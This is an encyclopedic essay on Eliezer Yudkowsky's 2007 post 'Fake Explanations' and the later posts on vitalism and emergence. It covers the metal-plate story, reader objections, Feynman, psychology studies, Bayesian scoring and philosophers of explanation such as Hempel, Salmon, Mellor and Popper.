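# Fake explanations: Eliezer Yudkowsky on answers that would have fit any outcome

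## The metal plate and the students' answer

A fake explanation is a phrase that someone offers as the cause of an event but would have offered just as readily if the opposite had happened. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Fake Explanations*, a short post about some physics students and a metal plate. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 20 August 2007. He argues that scientific vocabulary can hide complete ignorance, even from the speaker. He soon used the idea to criticize the word "emergence", and the idea now comes up in disputes over why AI systems can do what they do.

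*Fake Explanations* belongs to a series that Yudkowsky titled "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", shortened to "Mysterious Answers" in the book version. The next piece in the book is "Guessing the Teacher's Password", which he wrote two days later and which returns to the same plate.

### The story and its source

An instructor calls a group of physics students into a room where a wide, square metal plate stands next to a hot radiator. Each student touches the plate and finds that the side next to the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. The instructor asks why this happens. Some students suggest convection, with air currents carrying the heat around, and others suggest strange metals in the plate. Nobody says "I don't know" or that it seems impossible. The instructor had turned the plate around before the students came in, so the heated side now faces away from the radiator.

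The story is a joke, which Yudkowsky credits in a footnote to Joachim Verhagen, whose *Science Jokes* is an internet collection. Yudkowsky evidently also commented beneath the post, admitting that he had no idea whether anything like this ever happened. He guessed that in a real class at least one student would see through it. The students are probably invented, so their answers illustrate a mistake but are no evidence about how real students think.

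Yudkowsky had told the story before, in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), a long essay on probability and scientific reasoning. In that version the teacher is a woman, the students write their guesses down, and none of them writes that what they observe seems impossible. He says he has told the fable with different morals on different occasions. His usual moral is that a good reasoner should be more confused by fiction than by reality, and that someone who can explain any story equally well knows nothing. He adds that he has sometimes suppressed his own confusion at a story, accepted the story, and later learned that it was false. In the 2005 essay he draws a different moral, that the students did not understand what a scientific explanation is. They put words on paper and thought they were doing physics. He compares them to Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who said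 that all is fire and took this for a theory of everything.

Anyone who has stood near a radiator can notice that the plate is behaving oddly without knowing any physics, but explaining it properly takes measurements and some mathematics. The 2007 post is mostly about the need for a proper explanation, though its complaint that no student would stoop to "I don't know" is partly about noticing the oddness.

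### From heat conduction to magic

The 2007 post also adds a student who stammers that maybe it is "because of the heat conduction and so". Neither telling of the story itself includes heat conduction among the guesses. Yudkowsky presumably chose it because it is respectable physics, which makes it more surprising to call the answer empty than it would be if the answer were strange metals.

Yudkowsky asks whether this answer is a proper belief, one that determines what the student expects to happen, or just words that anyone can profess, however loudly. He then looks at the phrase "because of", which introduces a cause but can grammatically be followed by any noun. The student could equally have said "because of magic" or "because of phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off.

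The reader protests that magic is not a scientific explanation. Yudkowsky agrees that "heat conduction" and "magic" sound different, but says they differ in literary genre. Spock would say "heat conduction" on *Star Trek*, and Giles would say "magic" in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. A Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, ignores genre and judges an idea by whether it constrains anticipation, that is, whether it makes some future observations more expected and others less.

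Heat conduction would ordinarily lead one to expect the side of the plate near the radiator to be warmer, but the students have just felt the reverse. If "heat conduction" can also explain a cool near side, Yudkowsky says, it can explain pretty much anything. A student who uses the phrase "in such fashion" has in effect spread his bets evenly over every outcome, and as far as his expectations go, he might as well have said "magic". Yudkowsky is criticizing the student who names the theory without noticing that, taken seriously, it rules out what he has just felt, not the theory itself.

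A physicist in the same room would use the theory. She would measure the plate's temperature at several points and times. If the plate had settled into balance with its surroundings, a few readings would let her predict the others. The other readings would not match those predictions. From the pattern, she could work out without the instructor telling her that the plate had been in balance two and a half minutes ago (two minutes and fifteen seconds in the 2005 version), had then been turned, and was now settling again.

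Yudkowsky ends by arguing that the students' deeper error was thinking that they were doing physics. He considers their failure to constrain anticipation forgivable. But they also believed that saying "because of", followed by the sort of words Spock might say, made their answers scientific, when in his view they had only moved their magic from one genre to another.

The physicist Richard Feynman had made much the same complaint forty years earlier. In *What is Science?* (1969), the printed version of a talk he gave to American science teachers in 1966, he describes a first-grade textbook with pictures of a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike. Under each picture is the question of what makes it move, and the answer in the teacher's edition is "energy makes it move". Feynman objects that one could equally well say that God makes it move, or spirit, or "movability", or even that energy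 makes it stop. With that last remark he is in effect applying Yudkowsky's test, since the same word would fit the opposite outcome. In *You Can't Base The Meaning Of A Science Lesson On A Word*, another telling of the story, Feynman gives the textbook answer as "energy makes it go" and again adds that energy could make it stop just as well.

Feynman would rather have a child open the toy dog and look, and learn that you wound up the spring and that it pushes the gears round as it unwinds. He also suggests that teachers test pupils by asking them to say what they have just learned without using the new word. A pupil who can say nothing about the dog's motion without the word "energy" has learned only a definition. Feynman is gentler than Yudkowsky about this. He grants that people need words to talk to each other and that teachers have to teach them, but he objects to a first lesson that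 consists of a "mystic formula" for answering questions.

### Were the students wrong to guess?

Many of the comments on *Fake Explanations* take the students' side, and Anonymous_Coward gave the fullest defence. This commenter argued that heat conduction differs in kind from phlogiston because there is a known mechanism behind the words, with equations that one can write down and test. The instructor also asked the students to explain something on the spot, with no chance to take measurements. A student who says "I don't know" cannot be right, and one who says it is impossible is certainly wrong, since it happened, so the sensible course is to think of as many hypotheses as possible and offer the most likely one. Anonymous_Coward thought that most of the students would happily agree that their answers were poor, and that many would admit they did not believe them.

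Yudkowsky replied that this was a severe case of "déformation educationnelle", a mind bent out of shape by schooling. "I don't know" earns no credit in class, but it is still the rational thing to say when one does not know. Someone who applies the equations will see at once that they do not predict a warmer far side. The phrase is still magic to a student who has never learned them, and also to one who memorised them without using them, because "you've got to do the math or it doesn't count". The class had learned only so many phrases that semester and one of them had to be correct, so even if the teacher had said "You're right!", the student would have only an arbitrary string of words, like the passphrase to the teacher's login.

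This seems a good answer to the point about equations but a weaker one to the point about guessing. Another commenter pointed out that "I don't know" may be the true state of your beliefs according to probability theory and still be the wrong move according to decision theory, because it gets you no points. A student who knowingly guesses for marks has made no mistake about the plate. He even has a belief that constrains anticipation, though it is about the teacher. Only a student who mistakes his guess for physics makes the "deeper error", and we can't learn from a joke how common such students are.

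Guessing aloud may also help students learn. One commenter imagined the teacher responding to "heat conduction?" by asking what heat conduction suggests should happen here, which would teach the student more than silence would. On this view, Yudkowsky conflated making a guess with failing to see that the guess has no content, and his advice to say "I don't know" addresses that failure by discouraging guesses. When a commenter he addresses as Conchis suggested that guessing can be part of finding out, Yudkowsky answered only that the problem is guessing passphrases instead of things that control anticipation.

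Some readers were teachers. One reported giving half marks in exams for "I don't know but I will find out". Another reasonably asked whether this just gave students a new phrase to write down because their teacher wanted to hear it. Yudkowsky suggested that the students write down their best guesses and that the instructor then ask each of them how they could prove their guess false.

One commenter tells a story about a candidate who did what Yudkowsky wants. According to a former pupil of the architect Christopher Alexander, Alexander sat an entrance test for physics at Cambridge in which candidates had to measure the earth's magnetic field. His result was wrong by far more than experimental error could explain. He repeated the key part, got the same figure, and spent the rest of his time writing down a hypothesis about what had gone wrong. He was the only candidate to correctly identify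 the cause, a massive electromagnet running on the floor below. The anecdote is second-hand, but it shows that an exam need not force anyone to choose between a blank page and a password, if the examiner is willing to read the explanation.

Yudkowsky took up the argument at more length in *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007). At nine, he was proud of knowing from popular books that light, sound and matter were waves. Years later he spent three days, on and off, thinking about the wave equation until it seemed obvious, and then realised that he had never known what a physicist meant by "wave". He argues that a sentence such as "light is made of waves" is a pattern of sound, which may or may not call up a hypothesis in the listener's mind. Schools give a gold star for the sound, so pupils come to think that the sound itself is true or false.

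Yudkowsky supposes that the teacher has used three phrases during the semester: heat convection, heat conduction and radiant heat. The student picks one. Yudkowsky says this is an attempt to guess the teacher's password, not a hypothesis about the plate. He then asks whether he is being too harsh and concedes, as he did not in his reply to Anonymous_Coward, that "Heat conduction?" can be a first step if the student goes on to ask what the phrase means, what to expect from the equation behind it, and why the plate does not behave that way. His imagined student notices that she is confused. She wonders whether the near side only feels cooler because it is made of something that passes less heat to her hand, so she measures the temperature. That idea turns out to be wrong, and she thinks of holding a match to the plate to see how the heat spreads.

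The student doesn't need the equation either. If she only pictures something flowing, and so holds a match near the cooler side to find out where the heat goes, her idea is already connected to experience. This standard is much easier to meet than "do the math", and I think it is more defensible, since most good experimenters under twelve could meet it. Yudkowsky is still strict about students who offer only the phrase. He thinks that without a teacher to say "wrong", people settle on a password and stop there, and he says that humanity was stuck this way for thousands of years.

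In *The Value of Learning Names* (2010), the blogger Jeff Kaufman offers a different defence. He accepts that a child who has learned to say "gravity" when asked why things fall cannot predict anything new, such as that a feather and a bag of rocks fall equally fast in a room without air. But he argues that human knowledge is so large that everyone needs an index to it, and that the name is an entry she can use to find a better theory when she needs one. In his best example, his chemistry class learned the ideal gas equation well enough to use it, then heard that van der Waals corrections would make it more accurate for heavier molecules and unusual temperatures and pressures. The students did not learn the corrections, but they did learn the name of a better model and when they might want it.

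Kaufman is surely right about the value of the index, and Feynman's remarks on teaching words support this. It is less clear how much this helps the student at the plate. An index entry is useful to someone who looks it up, and a student who looked up heat conduction would find that it predicts the reverse of what he felt. Kaufman agrees that one should not mistake knowing that "matter is made of waves" for understanding more about the world. Another of his examples, that the prime minister is in charge "because they were elected", does not really belong with the others, because it excludes a coup and a hereditary title and so constrains anticipation a little.

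### Does scientific wording make an empty explanation more satisfying?

Yudkowsky gives no evidence that people confuse the genre of an explanation with its content, but psychologists have some. The best-known experiments are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues describe the design and test it again in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024).

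Weisberg's participants read descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and rated how satisfying the explanation was on a scale from −3 to +3. One of the 18 findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Each explanation also came in a version that opened with logically irrelevant information about brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry".

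The study compared 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the novices and the students but not among the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

Later evidence that neuroscience makes explanations more persuasive is mixed, though mostly favourable. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate such effects had largely failed. In their own two experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when its conclusion suited their existing beliefs and criticised the identical study when it did not. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) did find the effect among 385 college students, who rated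 both good and circular explanations more highly when they included superfluous neuroscience. Brain images added nothing beyond the text. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis, as summarised by Väth and colleagues, pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

Väth and colleagues ran two studies of their own. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one stayed close to zero (−0.04 without, 0.07 with). But this study used a single item, and the pattern stabilized only after about 400 students had taken part. The second study was a preregistered online survey with 430 participants and all 18 findings. In this one, irrelevant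 neuroscience did raise ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. Unlike Weisberg, Väth and colleagues found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones.

I find the average rating of the bad explanations most striking, and it has little to do with neuroscience. On the seven-point scale, the good explanations in the online survey averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20. The bad ones only restated the result in other words, yet people were on average very slightly satisfied with them. Even some experts with years in academia gave them two or three points. In the original study the corresponding averages were 0.88 and −0.28, a wider gap but still not a large one. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) cites a finding that people prefer an explanation that also supplies a vacuous label for the thing it explains,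 which is even closer to the case of the metal plate.

These experiments give Yudkowsky's remark about genres some support, at least for people without training, but they don't show that it is true of the students. The participants were judging explanations that someone else had written, with no teacher waiting and no marks to win. Unlike the students, who were shown a plate that had been turned around, none of them had to explain a result that contradicted the theory they were naming.

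## Why an answer that fits every outcome says nothing

Yudkowsky expects readers of the metal plate story to know a sentence from his earlier post *Your Strength as a Rationalist*: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." That post is about a mistake he once made in a chatroom. Someone there reported that a friend had called an ambulance for sudden chest pains, and that the paramedics had told him it was nothing and left. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who thought ambulance crews had to take everyone to hospital for fear of lawsuits. But his own doctors had always been right not to panic at his symptoms, so he answered that it must really be nothing. The friend had made the whole thing up. Yudkowsky had made his beliefs about medicine fit an event that never happened, and he concludes that a model is useful because of what it can't explain.

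The sentence sounds like a proverb, but it has an exact version in probability theory.

### A fixed supply of probability

*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes a light that flashes red, green or blue each time a button is pressed. Exactly one colour comes up, so the three probabilities must sum to 1. Yudkowsky compares probability to a lump of clay, since putting more on blue means taking some from red or green. Nobody can expect red with 75% probability and blue with 80%. Summaries of *Rationality*, the book version of his essays, give the more everyday example of a commentator who has 100 minutes to prepare an explanation for a result that has not come in yet, and who should spend most of them on the outcomes she thinks likely.

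Yudkowsky says that people who explain an event afterwards go by a feeling that the explanation "fits", and nothing limits how many outcomes an explanation can seem to fit. Suppose a student says that heat conduction fits a cool near side, and would have said the same of a warm one. If "fits" meant "makes nearly certain", he would be giving two outcomes that exclude each other a total probability of almost 200%. The total can't exceed 100%, and since his explanation favours neither outcome, each gets 50%. Someone who had never heard of heat conduction would give the same probabilities, which is what "zero knowledge" means.

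Yudkowsky takes a historical example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. This reasoning violates probability theory. The probability of guilt before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is, so if fear would raise the probability, calm must lower it.

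Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two hypotheses, the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gave to the observation in advance:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

Yudkowsky also scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In base 2 the score is in bits, and a prediction scores 0 if it gave the outcome 100% and −1 if it gave it 50%. He chooses the logarithm partly because a player then does best by stating what she really believes. If the score were the probability itself, a player who thought red had a 50% chance and the other colours less would do best to bet everything on red. The logarithmic rule also gives two flashes the same total whether they are scored separately or together. If a player gives green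 60%, and then gives blue 25% once green has appeared, she has given the pair 15%, and the logarithm of 15% is the sum of the logarithms of 60% and 25%.

### A number between 0 and 99

Yudkowsky's main example is an experiment that produces a whole number from 0 to 99, such as the last two digits of the price of a bag of crushed walnuts. A precise theory assigns a 90% probability to 51 and spreads the other 10% over the other numbers. A vague theory assigns 90% to "a number in the fifties", or 9% to each of the ten numbers. The maximum-entropy hypothesis, which expresses complete ignorance, assigns 1% to every number.

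Yudkowsky supposes a 50% chance that the price wanders over all the digits, a 25% chance that it stays within some block of ten, and a 25% chance that it never changes. There are ten possible blocks and a hundred possible fixed numbers, so each block starts at 2.5% and each fixed number at 0.25%. The starting odds for a particular fixed number, a particular block, and a price that wanders over all the digits are therefore 1:10:200.

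| | Precise (51) | Vague (the fifties) | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds at the start | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Probability given to 51 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Odds after one 51 | 90 | 90 | 200 |
| Odds after a second 51 | 810 | 81 | 20 |
| Final probability | 89% | 9% | 2% |

The precise theory predicted 51 with 90% confidence, the vague theory predicted a number in the fifties with the same confidence, and both were right. Each reading of 51 still favors the precise theory by a factor of ten, because the vague theory spread its 90% over ten numbers, nine of which did not turn up. Giving every number in the fifties the same probability that the precise theory gives 51 would require a total of 900%.

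A precise theory does badly when its predictions miss, though. If the readings are 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory gives the whole series a probability of roughly one in a thousand, while the precise theory and complete ignorance each give it about one in a million. The vague theory then wins easily, even after allowing for the starting odds.

### Putting numbers on the plate

Yudkowsky doesn't do the following calculation for the plate, and its figures are only illustrative. Suppose a student thinks, before touching anything, that there is a 2% chance that the instructor has turned the plate around. If he has, the near side will feel cool with 99% probability, and if he hasn't, with 0.1%. The odds start at 2 to 98. The likelihood ratio is 990 to 1, so feeling that the near side is cool raises the odds to about 20 to 1, and the probability from 2% to about 95%.

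| Hypothesis | Probability of a cool near side | Score if cool | Score if warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructor turned the plate | 99% | −0.01 bits | −6.6 bits |
| Nobody touched the plate | 0.1% | −10 bits | −0.001 bits |
| "Heat conduction, somehow" | 50% | −1 bit | −1 bit |

"Heat conduction, somehow" loses one bit whatever the student feels. Oddly, it scores nine bits better on the actual finding than the hypothesis that the plate was untouched. Yudkowsky accepts results of this kind, since a confidently wrong theory does worse than complete ignorance. But a student who said "I don't know" would have earned the same score without claiming to offer a physical explanation.

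The empty hypothesis can even be the most probable one for a while. Suppose a careful student reserves 10% for "something I haven't thought of", which also gives 50% to either finding, and leaves 2% for a turned plate and 88% for an untouched one. After one touch, "something I haven't thought of" has about 71% and the turned plate 28%. That seems sensible for someone who has touched a strange plate once, and she can learn more with a thermometer. If the turned-plate hypothesis gives 90% to the correct value of the next reading, while "something I haven't thought of" gives 5% to each of twenty values, one reading makes the turned plate about 7 times as probable as the alternative, which is why Yudkowsky's physicist takes several measurements.

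### What the heat equation forbids

Her theory is the diffusion equation for heat, ∂T/∂t = α∇²T, where T is the temperature at a point, t is time, and α is a number that depends on the material. The right-hand side is positive when a point's neighbours are on average warmer than it is, so the point warms up, and negative when they are cooler, so it cools down.

If nobody has touched the plate, it is the same metal throughout, and the radiator is the only source of heat, the far side cannot stay warmer than the near side. It would lose heat to the air and to the rest of the plate, with nothing to replace it. The equation therefore rules out a warmer far side once the plate's temperatures have settled. It also rules out a warmer far side while the plate is heating up from room temperature, because the heat arrives from the other end. In the simplest case, which ignores the heat that escapes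 from the faces, the temperature of a settled plate falls in a straight line from the near edge to the far edge. If the near edge is at 50 degrees and the middle at 40, the far edge must be at 30.

The equation allows for a cool near side. It describes how temperatures change from any starting pattern, and someone who turns a hot plate around has supplied an unusual one. The near side then warms and the far side cools. One commenter on *Fake Explanations* pointed out that heat conduction is therefore part of the true answer and thought the student deserved some credit for knowing where to start. This is fair, but the plate is unusual because of its starting temperatures, and the student has not explained those.

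The same physics supports Yudkowsky's reply to Anonymous_Coward that the equations behind conduction count only for someone who uses them. To his credit, he holds his own vocabulary to this standard. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, he sums up his theory in an imposing paragraph about probability density, then says a listener who has seen no calculations has learned only to recite it. He calls the word "Bayesian" meaningless except as an instruction to apply some mathematics.

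### Tricks and strange metals

The commenter who wanted to give the student some credit also wrote that a physics student is right to look for physics before "trickery", which is the sort of hypothesis that explains everything. That is true of "it was some trick", because an instructor who plays tricks could have produced a warm near side, a cool one or a plate that hums. The phrase doesn't help predict what a thermometer will read in five minutes. "The instructor turned the plate" does help, because it implies that the near side will warm up and the far side will cool down.

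The calculation above gave this one trick the whole 2%, which is generous. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with a coin. Someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin is fixed to produce some particular sequence, flips it ten times and gets a random-looking result. That result was about a thousand times more likely if the coin was fixed to produce it than if the coin was fair. But the 1% is spread over 1,024 possible sequences, so this one started with only about a thousandth of it, and the chance that the coin is fixed remains about 1%. If the next ten flips give the same sequence again, the odds become about 10 to 1 that the coin is fixed. Likewise, if the 2% is split equally among ten tricks, and the other nine don't affect which side is warm, the turned plate starts at 0.2% and a single touch raises it only to about two-thirds.

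The best objection came from a commenter who noticed that the students used their hands. A hand responds to the heat flowing into it rather than directly to temperature, so a baking tin feels hotter than a cake at the same temperature. If the side near the radiator were a poorly conducting plastic painted to look like metal, and the far side were a good conductor, the near side might feel cooler while being hotter. Yudkowsky had given an imagined student much the same idea in *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, but in the original post "strange metals" is one of the foolish answers.

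On this reading the student's explanation isn't foolish. It requires a material closer to plastic than to metal, since any ordinary metal passes heat to the skin so readily that the hand feels roughly the metal's own temperature. But it rules out some outcomes. A thermometer must show that the near side is hotter, and if the radiator is switched off and the plate cools to room temperature, the far side should feel colder, because it will now draw heat out of the hand faster. Another commenter guessed that the students who proposed strange metals had noticed that the heat was the wrong way round and were looking for some hidden path to the far end. A third had read the post at about age eleven, had been telling people the story ever since, and was dismayed never to have thought of this reading. This reader concluded that people should be less quick to laugh at the student, since everyone who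 laughed had stopped at the first clever answer. We can't tell from the story whether the explanation is fake, because that depends on what the student would do with a thermometer.

### When the even spread is true

A hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly may be correct. Someone who believes that a coin is fair gives the same probability to each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty flips, and so scores −20 bits whatever happens. As Yudkowsky says, this does not refute the belief, because a low score matters only if some rival gave the outcome a higher probability in advance. Unlike "heat conduction, somehow," which predicts nothing, the belief also gives a narrow prediction for the number of heads. In a thousand flips, that number will fall between 450 and 550 more than 99% of the time.

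There is nothing wrong with spreading probability evenly over the outcomes, unless one offers that as an explanation. It isn't much of an achievement, though. A person who answers ten yes-or-no questions by saying "50%" each time is perfectly calibrated and scores −10 bits. Someone who says "90%" each time and is wrong twice is overconfident, but gets a better score of about −7.9. Under Yudkowsky's rule, people gain by admitting ignorance only when they have nothing better to offer.

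### Explaining without predicting, and the reverse

Philosophers of science were arguing about this long before 2007. Carl Hempel, whose work dominated the subject in the mid-twentieth century, held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he required explanations that use statistical laws to make the event highly probable.

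Wesley Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* describes a famous counterexample that Michael Scriven produced in 1959. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that occurs only in people who went through the earlier stages without penicillin. When someone develops paresis, untreated syphilis explains it. Yet only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis ever develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

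This is a serious problem for Hempel's requirement but not for Yudkowsky's. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to 25%, which constrains anticipation quite a lot, and nobody would cite syphilis to explain why a patient had escaped paresis. Similarly, Mellor (1976) argues in *Probable Explanation* that smoking helps to explain a man's lung cancer because it raises the chance of it, although most smokers die of something else. Mellor also comes very close to defining a fake explanation when he says that nothing explains an event if it would explain the event's failure to happen in just the same way.

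He was arguing against two philosophers who denied this, Richard Jeffrey and Salmon. Jeffrey said he would explain getting at least one head in two coin tosses by describing the random process and its probabilities, and that the same explanation would be just as good if there had been no heads. Salmon accepted that the same facts could explain why a patient recovered quickly from an infection or, if he hadn't, why he didn't. They reasoned that when a process is truly random, nothing further distinguishes the two outcomes, so anyone who knows the probabilities understands both equally well.

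Mellor replies that the lack of a better explanation does not make what we have an explanation: "To make Hell inescapable is not to make it Heaven." If ten tosses all come up tails, the fairness of the coin explains why they were not all heads, but not why they were all tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility, that quantum mechanics explains the probability that an atom will decay but not the individual decay. This seems the best answer. The theory then explains exactly what it constrains, and a physicist who can't say why this atom decayed today has not given a fake explanation.

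An explanation does have to constrain anticipation, at least in the weak sense of making some outcomes likelier than they would otherwise have been, but that isn't enough. Given the height of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole just as exactly from the length of the shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, and as Salmon notes, sailors could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton explained why. A student who had heard from the previous class that the near side would be cool would score almost perfectly and still have no idea why. These predictions don't identify the cause, and the logarithmic score does not measure whether they do.

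Yudkowsky admits that his standard for a technical theory is too strict, because it would have ruled out Darwin's. Evolution in the nineteenth century had no quantitative models and mostly explained what people had already seen. It seemed to need at least hundreds of millions of years, but physicists calculated that the sun could have burned for only about 40 million. Evolution turned out to be right, even though it was the vaguer theory. Yudkowsky calls such theories "semitechnical". If a theory answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, it ends up more than two hundred million times as probable as coin-flipping, assuming the two started out equally probable.

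### Popper's version

Karl Popper usually gets credit for the idea that a good theory forbids things, and Yudkowsky cites him for it. Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said his "thousandfold experience" made him sure. Popper replied that this experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He then imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory can explain both men as feeling inferior and needing to prove that they dared. Freud's can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation.

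Adler's answer is the plainest kind of fake explanation because it uses the same words for both men. Freud's is harder to recognise because its words change with the outcome, so one has to ask whether the whole theory made either man's behaviour more likely beforehand. Popper thought it did not. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which would have been in doubt if the 1919 eclipse photographs had shown no shift in the apparent positions of stars near the sun.

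Popper's criterion is falsifiability, meaning that some possible observation would conflict with the theory. Yudkowsky looks instead at how much the theory changes the probabilities of possible observations, which works better when an observation is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, one genuine counter-instance logically refutes a universal law but is never enough in practice, because the observer may be biased or the measurement wrong. The 0.1% in the plate calculation allows for such errors. Popper would probably not have welcomed restating his criterion in probabilities, since he denied that science uses inductive reasoning at all.

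Popper was also kinder to theories that fail the test. He did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, and he thought that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths. Empedocles, for example, had anticipated the theory of evolution. One commenter on *Fake Explanations* preferred this view to Yudkowsky's verdict of "magic". For Popper, an answer that predicts nothing is not yet science, but it may still lead to a testable idea.

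## Emergence as an explanation

Five days after the post about the metal plate, Yudkowsky wrote about an answer with no theory behind it. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (25 August 2007) discusses vitalism, the doctrine that living things differ from dead matter because they contain a vital force, or *élan vital*. He asks readers to imagine knowing some anatomy but no biochemistry, so that they know the hand contains muscles but not why muscles move and clay doesn't. A vitalist would have told them that vital force moves the muscles.

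Yudkowsky's main example is the great nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky remarks that Kelvin evidently got a tremendous kick out of not knowing something. One reader objected that "hitherto" leaves room for later science to succeed. It does, but Kelvin left much less room when he went on to call the growth of plants from a seed "infinitely different from any possible result" of atoms meeting by chance.

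Yudkowsky gives four signs of what he calls a mysterious answer. It stops people's curiosity without narrowing what they expect to observe. It describes no mechanism, only a substance or force that nobody can break down. The people who offer it are proud of their ignorance and like to say that the phenomenon defeats ordinary science. The phenomenon is also as mysterious after the answer as it was before. His comic example is the physician in Molière who explains that a sleeping drug works because it contains a "dormitive potency".

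The student who said "heat conduction" had misused a real theory, whose equation would have shown him that he was wrong. Someone who looked up vital force would find nothing to calculate with, and could not work out in advance whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it. Yudkowsky therefore says that calling it an explanation, "even a fake explanation like phlogiston", probably gives it too much credit. It was mainly a curiosity-stopper, an answer that ends the questioning. The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, since he also says vital force explains every outcome equally well, as a fake explanation does, but the student can still go on to learn the real theory.

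Vitalism may have had more content than this. Yudkowsky himself says that Friedrich Wöhler dealt it a major blow by synthesising urea, a component of urine, from ordinary chemicals. A reader pointed out that evidence can only hurt a theory that predicted something else. "A fair point!" Yudkowsky answered, and conceded that every such doctrine prohibits one experience, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. He conceded more than he made it sound. If vitalists held that no chemist could make the products of life from lifeless matter, their theory was wrong but not empty. But Wöhler made his urea in 1828, when Kelvin was a small child, and Kelvin was still a vitalist decades later. His version was about how living things direct the motion of particles, and the synthesis of urea has no bearing on that. Another commenter suggested adding a fifth sign to the list, that a mysterious answer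 is always in retreat.

Several readers added that vital force had been a reasonable guess before anyone knew biochemistry. Yudkowsky replied that seeing how reasonable a mistake once looked should teach us that sounding reasonable isn't enough. The next day he criticized emergence, an explanation still in use, so nobody could say he was judging it in hindsight.

### The complaint about the noun

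In *The Futility of Emergence* (26 August 2007), Yudkowsky starts from the usual definition of an emergent phenomenon as one that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements. He says that this definition, taken literally, fits everything above the level of a single quark. Calling a market crash emergent then amounts to pointing at it and saying "It's not a quark!", which nobody would accept as an explanation.

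Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model with parts one can examine, as when chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. He objects when people use the noun "emergence" as if it were itself the cause, since nobody would try to explain gravity by "arisence". Yudkowsky, who calls emergence "the junk food of curiosity", says he has lost track of how often people have told him that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as though that explained it. Someone who learns this can make no new prediction about how any mind will behave. He finds all four signs here, including the pride, because enthusiasts contrast the science of emergence with merely mundane sciences.

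The premise about quarks is too strong. In 2017 a defender of the word "emergence" pointed out that some properties of large things are just sums of their parts' properties. An ant colony's weight, for example, is the total weight of its ants, whether or not they interact. If a property is emergent only when the parts lack it altogether, the colony's weight isn't emergent, but its ability to find the shortest path to food may well be.

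The rest of the complaint does apply to some published writing. Athenaeum Review's *Emergence* (2024) lists political chaos, ideological conflict and rival mobs on social media, and concludes that such crises are "best understood as due to a process often called 'emergence'". A reader who knew only this could not tell whether to expect more or less chaos next year. The essay also mentions new models of change from several academic disciplines, and any explanation would have to come from those.

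### Deleting the word

Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether anything changes. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". Likewise, the behaviour of an ant colony becomes the outcome, rather than the emergent outcome, of the interactions of many ants. He also suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical", the word he says people had to use before "emergence" came along, so that intelligence becomes a "magical" product of neurons firing. He implies that each version fits exactly the same outcomes.

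He prefers to say that we can predict some of what an ant colony does from models that include only individual ants, with no variables for the colony as a whole, and that this shows we understand how the colony's behaviour arises from theirs. Unlike the original sentence, this could easily turn out to be false. The models might predict badly, or might work only after someone added a variable for the whole colony's hunger.

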